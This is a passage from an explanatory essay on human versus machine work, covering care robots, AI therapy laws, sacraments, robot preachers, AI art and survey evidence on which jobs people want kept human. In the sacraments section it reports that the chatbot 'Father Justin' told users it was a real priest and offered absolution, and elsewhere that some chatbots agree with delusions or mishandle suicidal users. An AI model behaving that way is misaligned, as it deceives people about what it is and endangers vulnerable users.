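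Needing help seems to weaken people's preference for a human carer, at least for some personal care tasks. *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, a survey in Hong Kong, found that independent older people preferred a human for every personal care task. Those who already depended on help were less inclined to want a human for bathing, dressing, shaving and brushing their teeth, and for some tasks leaned towards a robot. Healthy people's opinions are therefore a poor guide to what care-dependent people want.

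*The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* offers an explanation. A woman who washes herself with a mechanical aid is using a tool to do what she has always done alone, but a carer's presence may feel like an intrusion. The argument covers only activities that people normally do in private, so it doesn't justify leaving her alone with a robot for the rest of the day.

Shame also affects what people are willing to say. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* cites a study in which US service members reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in their standard assessment after deployment. In a small set of interviews, *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment* found that patients with social anxiety who had used an AI therapist valued that nobody could see them using it. They also felt that something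 was missing, and one described the AI as "cast in a mold".

People are less ashamed in front of a machine than in front of a person, but also less comforted by it, because they don't believe anyone is there to judge them or care about them. If they came to believe a machine could feel, they might be more embarrassed to have it help them wash or use the toilet, but more comforted by it when they are ill.

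Often the alternative to a machine is nobody. Inzlicht and Cameron's team point out that people grow tired of empathising and favour their own ethnic or religious group, whereas a chatbot is available to a stranger at any hour. Elizabeth Dunn, the texting study's senior author, says that AI companions might help people more isolated than students, such as elderly adults. One social robot, ElliQ, prompts its users to contact relatives, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. That seems a better design than one that takes up time users would otherwise spend with relatives.

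### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The work is physically demanding, and in 2017 it paid an average of 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. In a government survey, 14% of people who had left care work blamed back pain. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 2017 to study what happened when nursing homes brought in robots. Some robots helped staff lift residents or helped residents move about, while others monitored beds or provided simple communication.

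Homes that buy robots may differ from other homes in many ways, so comparing them directly could mislead. The researchers instead used differences in the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise. The subsidies typically covered half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen. If these plans affected staffing only by making robots cheaper, they work like a natural experiment. The researchers also checked that prefectures with and without subsidies had looked similar beforehand.

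Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* estimates that robots increased retention by 28% for care workers and 39% for nurses across about 860 homes. Those are very large effects for such modest devices. In later surveys, which the researchers summarised for the Cato Institute, doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with only 3% more caregivers. The two sets of figures measure different things, but both suggest that robots did not replace carers.

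Automating a task might also remove the comfort that goes with it, as when a nurse checks a drip, and the later surveys offer some evidence on this. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that carers in homes with more robots shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. These homes used fewer restraints and had fewer bed sores, though robots that helped residents move about were associated with more falls. None of these outcomes measures whether residents felt that anyone cared about them. All the extra staff in the 2017 data were on flexible, often part-time contracts, so residents may have seen more people but known each of them less well.

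### Laws on AI therapy

Therapy involves both practical tasks and a relationship with the therapist. Rubin and Arnon's team suggest that patients differ in how much they want practical tools and how much they want human connection. Someone who wants exercises for panic attacks may do well with a computer program, while someone who needs a confidant probably won't. Patients can also be wrong about which they need.

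Illinois set stricter limits in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administration and for support such as keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent if that use involves recording or transcribing sessions. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, conduct therapeutic conversations, detect clients' emotions or produce treatment plans without their review and approval. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada had passed a law that June against offering AI as a provider of professional mental health care. Earlier that year, Utah took the milder step of requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

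Supporters of the Illinois law mostly argued from safety, with good reason, since some chatbots agree with delusions or mishandle suicidal users. But that argument gets weaker as chatbots improve. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a program called Therabot on 210 adults for four weeks. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, more than in the control group. Because the control group was on a waiting list, the trial shows that Therabot was better than waiting but doesn't show whether it was as good as a therapist. Waiting is still the relevant comparison for patients who can't get a therapist.

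To justify a permanent ban, legislators would have to argue that a human relationship is part of what therapy is, or that patients are owed one even if they would rather do without. The first claim is plausible for therapies that work through the relationship and much less so for breathing exercises. The Illinois act also exempts religious counselling and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

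### Sacraments

Some church rules make a rite valid only if a human minister performs it. In Catholic canon law, only an ordained priest can consecrate bread and wine at Mass or absolve a penitent. On Catholic teaching, a penitent would therefore receive no absolution from a machine, even if it spoke the words perfectly.

Unlike a nurse's comfort, absolution has little to do with the feelings of the person who gives it. The Donatists, a North African movement, rejected the sacraments of unworthy clergy. Since Augustine's dispute with them, the Church has held that a minister's sins do not invalidate a sacrament. A bored priest therefore absolves as effectively as a devoted one, provided he intends to do what the Church does.

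A sacrament's validity also does not depend on what the people present experience. In 2020 Matthew Hood, a priest in Detroit, watched a video of his infant baptism and heard the deacon say "We baptize you" instead of "I baptize you". The Vatican had just ruled that the altered words made a baptism invalid. Although nobody had noticed anything missing for years, Hood had never been baptised, so his ordination was invalid too. He had to receive the sacraments again, and the archdiocese had to contact people he had ministered to.

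Baptism is the clearest example of a rule that excludes machines. In an emergency, canon law allows even a non-Christian to baptize, but it still requires a human being with the right intention. A robot that poured the water and said the words would meet neither requirement. Jewish law similarly requires a qualified scribe to write a Torah scroll with the proper intention, so the scroll that a robot wrote in ink at the Jewish Museum Berlin in 2014 was unfit for use in a synagogue.

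Catholics base these rules on the belief that a priest acts in the person of Christ through an office that bishops have handed down since the apostles. The rules therefore don't exclude machines merely by definition, as an outsider may suspect. Anyone who rejects that belief has no reason to accept excluding machines, but no improvement in machines would weaken the case for it among those who share the belief.

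In April 2024, the group Catholic Answers launched a chatbot called Father Justin with the image of a priest. The chatbot told some users that it was a real priest and offered one of them absolution. Believers objected to a chatbot posing as a priest, and within days the group removed the collar and title and presented Justin as a lay theologian. It could still answer questions about doctrine, which has never required ordination.

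### Sermons and robot preachers

The value of a sermon depends less clearly on a human writing it, because the congregation can learn from the words whoever wrote them. In February 2026 Pope Leo XIV nevertheless told priests in Rome not to prepare homilies with AI. He said that preaching means sharing faith, which AI can never do, and that priests who stop using their brains will lose the ability. In an interview published in 2025, he had also refused to authorise an AI version of himself that would give people a virtual audience.

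Clergy were reading out other people's sermons long before AI. From 1547 the Church of England issued official homilies for its clergy to read aloud, partly because it did not trust many of them to write their own. A priest who reads out a machine's text is doing something similar, except that believers wrote the old homilies. The pope's objection is strongest if the congregation expects to hear what their own priest believes, and weaker if they mainly want a clear explanation of the day's reading.

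Experiments suggest that listeners care whether a preacher is human. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) first reports a study at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar has given sermons since 2019. Visitors who had heard Mindar found their preacher less credible, and donated less, than visitors who had heard a human priest. The researchers got similar results at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where they randomly assigned people to a human or robot preacher.

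Neither temple study held the performance fixed, because a robot's voice and movements differ from a priest's. The third study came closer by having participants read a sermon online, with only the stated author differing. Participants again found the AI less credible, partly because they did not think it had a mind. This fits the researchers' theory that people take up a religion from those who seem to believe it and make sacrifices for it. A machine has nothing to sacrifice for a religion, just as it gives up nothing when it offers sympathy.

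The temple that houses Mindar, a robot preacher, has no doctrine forbidding it. Mindar represents Kannon, a figure of compassion who can take any form, and the temple's steward, Tensho Goto, has said that a machine can represent the Buddha's path as well as a tree can. Worshippers can therefore doubt a robot preacher even when their religion has no rule against one.

Catholic doctrine also provides for people whom no priest can reach, like many hospital patients in the spring of 2020. Pope Francis told them to speak to God directly, with sincere sorrow and the intention to confess later. A chatbot could help a dying patient find the words of a prayer, but the patient would not need it to stand in for the priest. An elderly man who can't get out of the bath has no such alternative to a carer, so if none is coming, he needs a machine that can lift him.

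## Art, craft and other human-made products

A carer has to be with the person she cares for, but a potter doesn't have to be present, or even alive, when someone eats from her bowl. If a machine made a bowl of the same shape, weight and glaze that diners couldn't tell from hers, many people would still rather own the potter's, and some would pay more for it. Philosophers, critics and economists have offered several explanations of what these buyers want, and a machine could already supply part of it.

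### What an identical object can lack

The philosopher Denis Dutton argued in "Artistic Crimes" (1979) that every work of art is the result of a performance, in which someone solved problems with the means they had. To admire the work is partly to admire how well they did it, and a forgery is objectionable because it misrepresents what its maker achieved. The English pianist Joyce Hatto is an example. Critics marvelled at the range of recordings released under her name while she was old and ill. In 2007, the year after she died, her husband admitted that he had taken them from other pianists' records. His admission didn't change how the recordings sounded, but nobody could admire them any longer as Hatto's playing.

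Human pianists made all those recordings, so on Dutton's view a human origin is not enough. It also matters who performed and under what conditions. A machine's picture may also record an achievement, mostly that of the engineers who built the model, and people can admire it for that. It cannot record a painter's struggle with wet plaster, because the machine produces the picture without that struggle.

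Walter Benjamin, a German critic writing in the 1930s, looked to the object's history instead. He thought an original painting has an "aura", which comes from its "unique existence at the place where it happens to be". Its history might include the church where it hung, the family that sold it and the damp that cracked one corner. A reproduction has none of this. Benjamin also saw some good in this loss, because he thought copies could free art from ritual and bring it to a mass public.

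An aura doesn't require a human maker. A factory-made watch that stopped when the bomb fell on Hiroshima has one, and a robot's painting could acquire one over a century. Most AI images start at a disadvantage because they are files with no original. Benjamin thought photographs had no original either, but dealers overcame this by selling signed prints in limited editions. In 2011 a print of Andreas Gursky's photograph *Rhein II*, from an edition of six, sold for $4.3 million. Adler (2023), in *Artificial Authenticity*, points out that the markets for art and for NFTs (digital tokens that record ownership of a file anyone can copy) both depend on a sharp division between original and copy. NFT prices have since collapsed, so calling something an original doesn't guarantee that it will keep its value.

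A work can also be a communication from one person to others. A poem about a dead child reads differently if no parent wrote it. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes two studies by Wu and Holmes, in which 399 Americans listened to instrumental music and reported whether they imagined a story. In the first, everyone heard unattributed pieces by human composers, including Beethoven and Debussy. The more strongly listeners believed a computer had composed a piece, the less likely they were to imagine a story. That could be because music that suggests no story sounds mechanical, but listeners also engaged less with human music when it was labeled as AI.

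People can communicate through a machine. If a father has an image model draw the family's late dog for his daughter, the picture conveys his message, though he chose fewer of its details than if he had drawn it himself. A model could communicate something of its own only if it had something to express, which raises the same doubts about machine minds as artificial sympathy does.

Effort is one of the easier qualities of handmade work for a machine to supply. In 1899 the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that people would value a handmade silver spoon more than an identical-looking machine-made one of base metal once they knew which was which, mainly because the handmade spoon's cost displays wealth. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* replies that people also value the deliberate labour and expertise in human work. But a machine can be expensive, and people can see it work hard. *Humans versus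 AI* (Bellaiche et al., 2023) cites an experiment in which people judged computer-made art less harshly after watching videos of robots physically producing it.

Some buyers want a thing partly because others can't have it. An AI picture can be exclusive too. A company could print one copy and delete the file, though buyers would have to trust the company not to generate an almost identical picture later.

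### Handmade goods and AI labels

In *The Handmade Effect* (2015), Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer told shoppers that the same product was either handmade or machine-made. People found it more attractive when they thought it was handmade, partly because they felt it symbolically contained love. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for perceived effort, quality and uniqueness. People preferred handmade gifts for those they loved but not for more distant acquaintances, and buyers paid more for handmade goods when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the best performance for their money.

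Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) found that people preferred human to robotic labour more strongly for symbolic goods, which express something about their owner, than for goods bought for their function. They traced the difference to a desire for uniqueness. If that is right, a person might care whether a human designed the frames of her glasses but not whether a human ground the lenses.

Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on how labelling art as AI-made changes people's judgements of it. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) pooled many studies in a meta-analysis and found that an AI label slightly reduced how much people liked a work and even how favourably they judged its colours and shapes. The label moderately reduced how much meaning and skill they found in it. Some of this reduction is justified, because a picture that nobody drew doesn't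 show anyone's skill at drawing.

The effects varied greatly between studies. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that they were stronger among older participants, and stronger online than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij told Dolan that many experiments present AI as an autonomous artist, whereas artists mostly use it as a material. These experiments may therefore measure reactions to the idea of an autonomous AI artist, which viewers seldom encounter in a gallery.

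*Not all AI is created equal* is a broader meta-analysis of how consumers respond to AI, in finance and healthcare as well as entertainment. Its statistical supplement, *Descriptive Statistics*, covers 440 estimates from studies with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favourably than to humans. The gap was about the same (0.23) in studies that described the AI as performing equally well, which is the closest this literature comes to holding the result fixed. There was no gap when the human alternative was not an expert. This suggests that many participants wanted expertise rather than human involvement for its own sake.

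The label effect is most consistent in creative writing. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People rated writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped write it, and this penalty persisted despite several attempts to reduce it. The researchers attribute the penalty to a loss of perceived authenticity.

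However, people may prefer work labelled as human-made for reasons other than wanting contact with a person. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 AI models to compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. Labels shifted people's preferences towards the passage labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, and the models' preferences by 34.3 points. The models presumably do not want contact with a human author. They have learned from human writing that AI prose is commonly considered inferior, and some readers may be repeating the same opinion.

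People may also value human work more when they compare it with AI work. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton and colleagues (2023) randomly labelled 28 images and found that people rated those marked as AI-made lower, especially on how expensive they looked. According to Columbia Business School, participants valued the same work less when AI was not mentioned in the experiment. MIT Sloan describes a similar result, in which people favoured content they knew a human had made but showed no aversion to AI content. A potter might therefore benefit from selling bowls beside machine-made ones.

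### When nobody labels the picture

Outside experiments, people often have to guess who made a picture. In late 2024, readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten guessed which of 50 pictures were made by humans. AI had made 26 of them, and the median reader got 60% right. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 9,152 people who had named a favourite picture and guessed whether a human made it. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6% of the time. This difference held for every picture, including the AI ones.

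People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or they may reason that anything so moving must have come from a human. These data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Even among readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, at least a third chose as their favourite an AI picture they believed was human-made. So when origins are hidden, some of the appreciation meant for human artists goes to machines. Buyers who prefer human work can direct their money to artists only if they can find out who made what.

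### When people have to pay

People can rate art without spending money on it. Auction buyers do spend money, but famous sales are weak evidence of how a typical buyer behaves. In November 2024 Sotheby's sold a portrait of Alan Turing by the robot Ai-Da for $1.08 million, and a few months later Christie's first auction devoted to AI art raised more than $700,000. Both sales offered novelty, and much of the art at Christie's came from well-known artists who use AI, so its buyers were still getting work by a human maker. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) recounts that artists protested against the Christie's sale because of how companies mine data and treat copyright. Their complaint was about unfair treatment, and training a model only on licensed work would address much of it even if no human painted the pictures.

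*What will be scarce?*, by the economist Alex Imas, describes experiments with Kristóf Madarász in which people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not have it. Participants were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for physical art prints, varying how much AI was said to be involved and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human work and 21% to the value of AI work.

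These percentages measure the gain from exclusivity, not the premium for human work as such. If a bidder would pay $10 for either print when many copies exist, the figures imply that she would pay $14.40 for a unique human print and $12.10 for a unique AI print. The human print would then be worth 19% more to her, even though she valued the two equally when neither was unique. Imas explains that any involvement of AI makes a work feel reproducible, however few copies the seller promises to make, so buyers only partly believe that it is exclusive.

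Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found no such premium for fiction. They gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the others knew ChatGPT had. They stopped the story partway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. Readers who knew about ChatGPT rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. Yet average bids, of about 18 cents, differed by only 0.2 cents between the groups, and the time people offered to work hardly differed either.

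About 37% of participants said that they would pay more for human writing. Their ratings showed a particularly large gap, of half a standard deviation, but their bids showed none. Some may have overstated their principles, or they may have wanted to know how the story ended. Someone halfway through a mystery will pay to learn who did it even if she disapproves of the author, and she might never have bought the book. The experiment shows that the label did not reduce what people would pay for an ending, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would choose an AI novel in a shop.

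### An experimental market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the strongest evidence against a human premium. They created a small market in computer games with 1,025 participants in three studies. They asked whether people design better products than AI does (outcome value) and whether buyers pay extra for a human designer (process value).

In Study 1, each of 296 participants designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, which rewrote the program. They could test each version before asking for changes. The competing AI games came from a language model that wrote a single paragraph of ideas for the same coding agent and couldn't test or revise the game.

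The participants then acted as customers, trying another person's game and stating the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery set the price, and designers received what customers were willing to pay. Half the market wasn't told how the games were made, while customers in the other half learned whether a game came from a participant "who worked with an AI" or from an AI on its own.

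Customers would pay an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for those designed by people. For Study 2, the researchers recruited 180 professionals. The 549 new customers in Study 3 also valued the professionals' games below the AI's, though by a smaller margin. Customers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. The AI's games were also ahead among the most valued games.

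The AI's advantage seems to have come from its ideas. Its instructions averaged 235 words, while a professional's messages about a game totaled 89 words on average and an amateur's totaled 60. Amateur designers expected their games to beat the AI's by 9 cents and professionals expected theirs to win by 17, but they changed their minds as soon as they read what the AI proposed.

Buyers may have preferred the AI's games simply because they were better, so these results do not show whether buyers care about human involvement. If they valued a human designer, the AI's lead should have shrunk once they knew who had designed each game. In the pooled data, the lead was 6.8 cents when customers did not know and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference well within chance. Customers who were not told could not guess the designer, so the label gave new information, and those who saw it correctly recalled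 it for 93% of games. Telling customers that the human designer would receive their money made no difference.

The estimates leave some room for a human premium. The published p-value for the pooled comparison implies a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so the data are compatible with a premium of 6 or 7 cents. That isn't trivial for games worth around 40 cents, but it would roughly cancel the AI's lead without giving human designers an advantage.

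A more important limit is that AI wrote the code for every game, so the disclosure only distinguished human ideas from AI ideas, both carried out by AI. If people stop paying a premium for human work as soon as AI is involved, as Raj and colleagues' writing experiments and Imas's account of art prints both suggest, then the label "worked with an AI" had already removed most of that premium. The experiment is good evidence that buyers won't pay extra when a human directs an AI, which matters because more and more creative work is done that way. But the experiment doesn't show that buyers of woodcarvings, for example, are indifferent to whether a person carved them.

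The test of skill was also narrow. Only 51 of the 180 professionals worked in games; the rest were graphic designers and content creators. Three short messages gave the professionals little chance to use their expertise. Conlon and Schwardmann reply that they handicapped the AI more than the people, which is true of testing and revision, but they agree that a task done in minutes may not represent projects that take weeks. They also doubt how far their results extend to markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

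Only the designers clearly valued human involvement. Just over 80% were at least moderately proud of their games, and before starting, they would have paid an average of about 41 cents to do the task rather than skip it, partly because they expected to earn money from it. Watching the AI design a game slightly reduced their pride. So a person can highly value making something even when her involvement adds nothing to its price.

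### Couriers and delivery robots

Delivery is a useful contrast because a parcel shows no trace of who carried it. *Human or Robot?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied parcel stations at 32 Chinese universities, where students could collect a package themselves or pay for a courier or robot vehicle to deliver it. Robots carried 57% of 241,517 packages delivered to students in 2024, and couriers carried 43%. Prices and waiting times differed between the two services, so these shares don't measure a preference for robots.

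Changes in price are more revealing. When one station cut its fee for a human courier from two yuan to one, a saving of about 14 US cents, the robot's share fell by 27 percentage points. When another made human delivery free, it fell by 20 points. When a third raised the robot's fee by 0.6 yuan, the share barely changed. In two or three of the four cases, a small price change altered many students' choice of courier.

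Students were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose a robot courier for condoms, lingerie and sex toys, after the researchers accounted for price and waiting time. Like some people who need help with washing, they seem to have wanted to avoid being judged. They were slightly more likely to choose a human courier in rain, snow or extreme temperatures, probably because they expected a person to cope better. That preference is about the outcome, so a robot that handled such weather well would remove it.

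### Why the results differ

Several differences between these studies could explain why some find a human premium and others don't. Researchers have tested a few of them directly.

| Possible explanation | Relevant test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People favour humans only when it costs nothing | Ratings and real bids for one story (Abel and Johnson) | AI label lowered ratings but not bids |
| It depends on the type of good | Human and robotic labour for symbolic and functional goods (Granulo and colleagues) | Stronger preference for human labour in symbolic goods |
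| Buyers need to know the maker | Named novelist against ChatGPT (Abel and Johnson) | No higher bids for the novelist; personal acquaintance not tested |
| The object has to be unique | One copy against many, for human and AI prints (Imas and Mandel) | Exclusivity added about twice as much to human work |
| AI help removes the premium | No test with games made entirely by people | Open |

Real stakes can't be the whole explanation. *Not all AI is created equal* found an average gap of 0.16 standard deviations in studies with real incentives and 0.22 in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 52 of its 440 estimates involved real incentives, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of incentives. Abel and Johnson's comparison is more direct because the same people gave ratings and bids, but it used only one story.

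The type of good probably matters, though the evidence comes from separate experiments that also differ in other ways. A print hangs on the wall for years and shows visitors something about its owner, while Conlon and Schwardmann's customers played a game alone for about a minute. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) plans an auction experiment that would compare types of goods more fairly. The researchers would sell art prints and mugs printed with haiku, after discarding any item whose origin people could guess. They would then match each human work with an AI work that people say they would pay about the same for. Each bidder would have £12 of real money and see only human works or only AI works, which would remove the side-by-side contrast that may have inflated earlier results.

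Uniqueness is the explanation with the best direct support, because Imas and Mandel varied both uniqueness and AI involvement. It would also explain the result for games, since software can be copied endlessly no matter who designs it. But nobody has yet varied the number of copies of a game, so for now this is only a plausible interpretation of two experiments.

The effect of knowing the maker personally is harder to study. Most of Abel and Johnson's readers knew Jason Brown only by his name and a short biography, and the game designers were anonymous, so neither case resembles buying a pot from a neighbour or owning a blanket your aunt knitted. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that familiarity between makers and buyers might produce a premium where a label did not. People's choice of handmade gifts for those they loved is consistent with this, although the relationship there was between giver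 and recipient, and the maker was usually a stranger to both.

Tastes are also changing. In the broad meta-analysis, the gap between humans and AI shrank from 0.42 standard deviations in studies from 2015 to 2019 to 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. People may be getting used to AI, or the AI in the later studies may have been better. De Rooij compares the resistance to AI art with early hostility to photography, which faded. Researchers writing in Scientific American found no strong automatic tendency to see either human or AI art as better, and concluded that people learn their moral objections over time. Those objections could strengthen or weaken. Painters did not disappear when photography became an art, but they largely lost the trade in cheap portraits, where customers had mostly wanted a likeness.

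## Which jobs the public wants kept human, and why

People who oppose giving a job to a machine may think that the machine would do it badly, or that using one would be wrong even if it did the job well. Improving the machine would address only the first objection. Most polls don't show which objection people have, because a parent who says that no robot should look after her children could mean either.

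Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School designed a survey to separate them, and published it in October 2025 as *Performance or Principle*. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes the method. Friis and Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it was at the time and then for an imagined AI that outperforms people at the job and costs less.

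The public supported automating about 280 of the 940 occupations (30%) with the AI of 2025, and about 545 (58%) with better and cheaper AI. Much of the resistance to automating jobs such as clerk, data entry keyer and transportation planner therefore came from doubts about the technology.

### Jobs that stay off limits

Friis and Riley also built a scale from 1 to 7 to measure moral repugnance, the judgement that using AI in a role is wrong however well it performs. The idea comes from research on taboo markets such as organ sales, as seminar slides from Victoria University of Wellington explain. Many people who admire a kidney donor would be appalled if the donor sold the kidney, although the patient would receive the same organ. About 12% of occupations, or some 113 job titles, provoked this kind of reaction to AI. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) gives the scores for ten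 jobs:

| High scores | | Low scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% of Jobs According to New Study* (2026) also lists artists and funeral workers among the jobs people most wanted to keep human.

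Moral repugnance explains only part of the public's resistance to machines that outperform people. The public still declined to automate 42% of occupations, but found automation strongly repugnant in only 12%. In the remaining 30% or so, as many as the public would already automate, people wanted to keep a human without thinking a machine deeply wrong. Some may simply like dealing with a person, which is Susskind's preference limit. Others may have felt sorry for the workers or doubted that the machine would be better.

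The order within the high-scoring group means little, because the survey's 23,570 ratings come to only about 25 per occupation. If ratings of one job had a standard deviation of two points, its average would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points. An error of that size could easily reverse the order of clergy and athletes, but no plausible error would explain the gap between clergy and file clerks.

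If only a human can run a marathon, no machine can do it better, so participants may have given the proposal to use machines as athletes a high score because it seemed absurd to them, not because it seemed morally wrong. Similarly, someone who thinks affection is part of looking after a child may deny that anything without feelings could do the job better than a person. Her objection is about performance, but her survey answer would look like an objection on principle.

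The hypothetical AI is also hard for respondents to imagine. In the bail experiments, people still doubted an algorithm after being told it was as expert as a judge. If Friis and Riley's participants had similar doubts, the 58% understates how many jobs they would give up to a machine that had proved its ability. The figure could also be an overstatement, since participants can agree to an imaginary nursery robot without having to leave a child with it. And when researchers ask the same question twice but describe a better machine the second time, participants can guess which way their answers are supposed to move.

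Jobs that the public resists giving to AI tend to pay better, and they disproportionately employ white people and women. Friis and Riley conclude that this resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality while reducing gender inequality. It gives little protection to cashiers, whose work Friis and Riley place among the jobs where public acceptance of AI exceeds what AI can do.

### People who say that nothing would change their minds

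A group led by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello asked what would change the minds of people who oppose AI. For *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, they surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses, including AI art, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it. Most opponents met three tests of moral conviction: their view would not change if the AI proved safe and beneficial, they thought a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and they thought it was wrong everywhere, even in societies that accept it.

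People don't always act on what they say in surveys, so the researchers later invited some participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, for a task in which using AI would help them. A person whose earlier moralisation score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. This is the best evidence that the convictions are real, because people gave up useful help to act on them. But stronger convictions reduced AI use without ending it. If someone with an average score used AI ten times, a person one standard deviation above would still have used it about six times.

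Attitudes to the different uses of AI were correlated, and a single underlying factor described them best. Someone who condemned AI art was likely to condemn legal AI as well. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's finding that participants distinguished sharply between priests and file clerks, because the factor concerns which people object, while the repugnance scores concern which jobs they object to. A person with a strong general dislike of AI can object more than her neighbour to machines in both jobs, while both object far more to the machine priest.

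Opponents typically defended their position with practical arguments, even when they had said that practical benefits would not change their minds. This is a problem for research that takes stated reasons at face value. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), for example, sorts people's written answers into cost-benefit and rule-based reasoning, and an opponent who has an absolute objection but writes about errors would be counted under cost-benefit. Oldemburgo de Mello's group suspects that the moral feeling comes first and the arguments afterwards. That is plausible, but people can also believe both that AI companions make users lonelier and that selling them is wrong, and someone asked to suppose that the companions are safe may not trust whoever would supply the proof.

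In a follow-up essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what people know about the technology. Her former supervisor Michael Inzlicht stresses in his introduction that people who moralise AI are a minority, even if a loud one.

### Lines drawn inside a job

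Asking whether a machine should replace therapists invites a yes or a no, but people give more mixed answers about their own tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. They were asked how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, with answers scored from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

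The amount of help people wanted from AI averaged 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, and was lowest for mental health and emotional support, at 1.51. For mental health, 32% of answers were "none", compared with 10% for travel, so about two thirds still wanted at least a little help. Among those who wanted some help with emotional distress, 92% described it as advising or supporting them, and one called it "a sounding board". People can find a therapist's job among the most repugnant to automate and still welcome some help from a machine. Similarly, Allwork.Space reports roughly 94% support for using AI to assist workers rather than replace them.

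Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of a task but want to keep the final say themselves. Their evidence that people want the final say is weaker than their evidence that people want AI to do much of the work. Only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request to review, approve or overrule what the AI did, and the researchers asked the question only of people who already wanted some automation. The sample also leaned in favour of AI, with 62% viewing it positively.

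Trust in the AI was the main factor associated with wanting more automation. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with wanting about half a point more automation. People who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling without the task wanted slightly less. That worry is about a kind of process value that customers seldom share, because it belongs to the person doing the work.

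Workers have the same reason to hold on to parts of their jobs, and a financial one too. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a Stanford survey of 1,500 workers about tasks they do themselves, found that they favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after being asked to consider job loss and reduced enjoyment. When asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

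The public also separates making a moral decision from checking that someone has followed a rule. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 people in which the average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for deciding what was right, though individual answers varied a great deal. Of those asked about deciding, 52% said that moral situations are too emotional, subjective or complex for a machine, compared with 33% of those asked about checking. But 35% of the second group mentioned machines' lack of ulterior motives as an advantage, which is a reason to prefer a machine for what it is as well as for its accuracy.

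### Outside the United States

Nearly all this evidence is American, but *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much a person needs each of eight traits, including warmth, fairness and competence, to do each job well. They then rated how far AI could ever have those traits, and how much they feared AI in each job.

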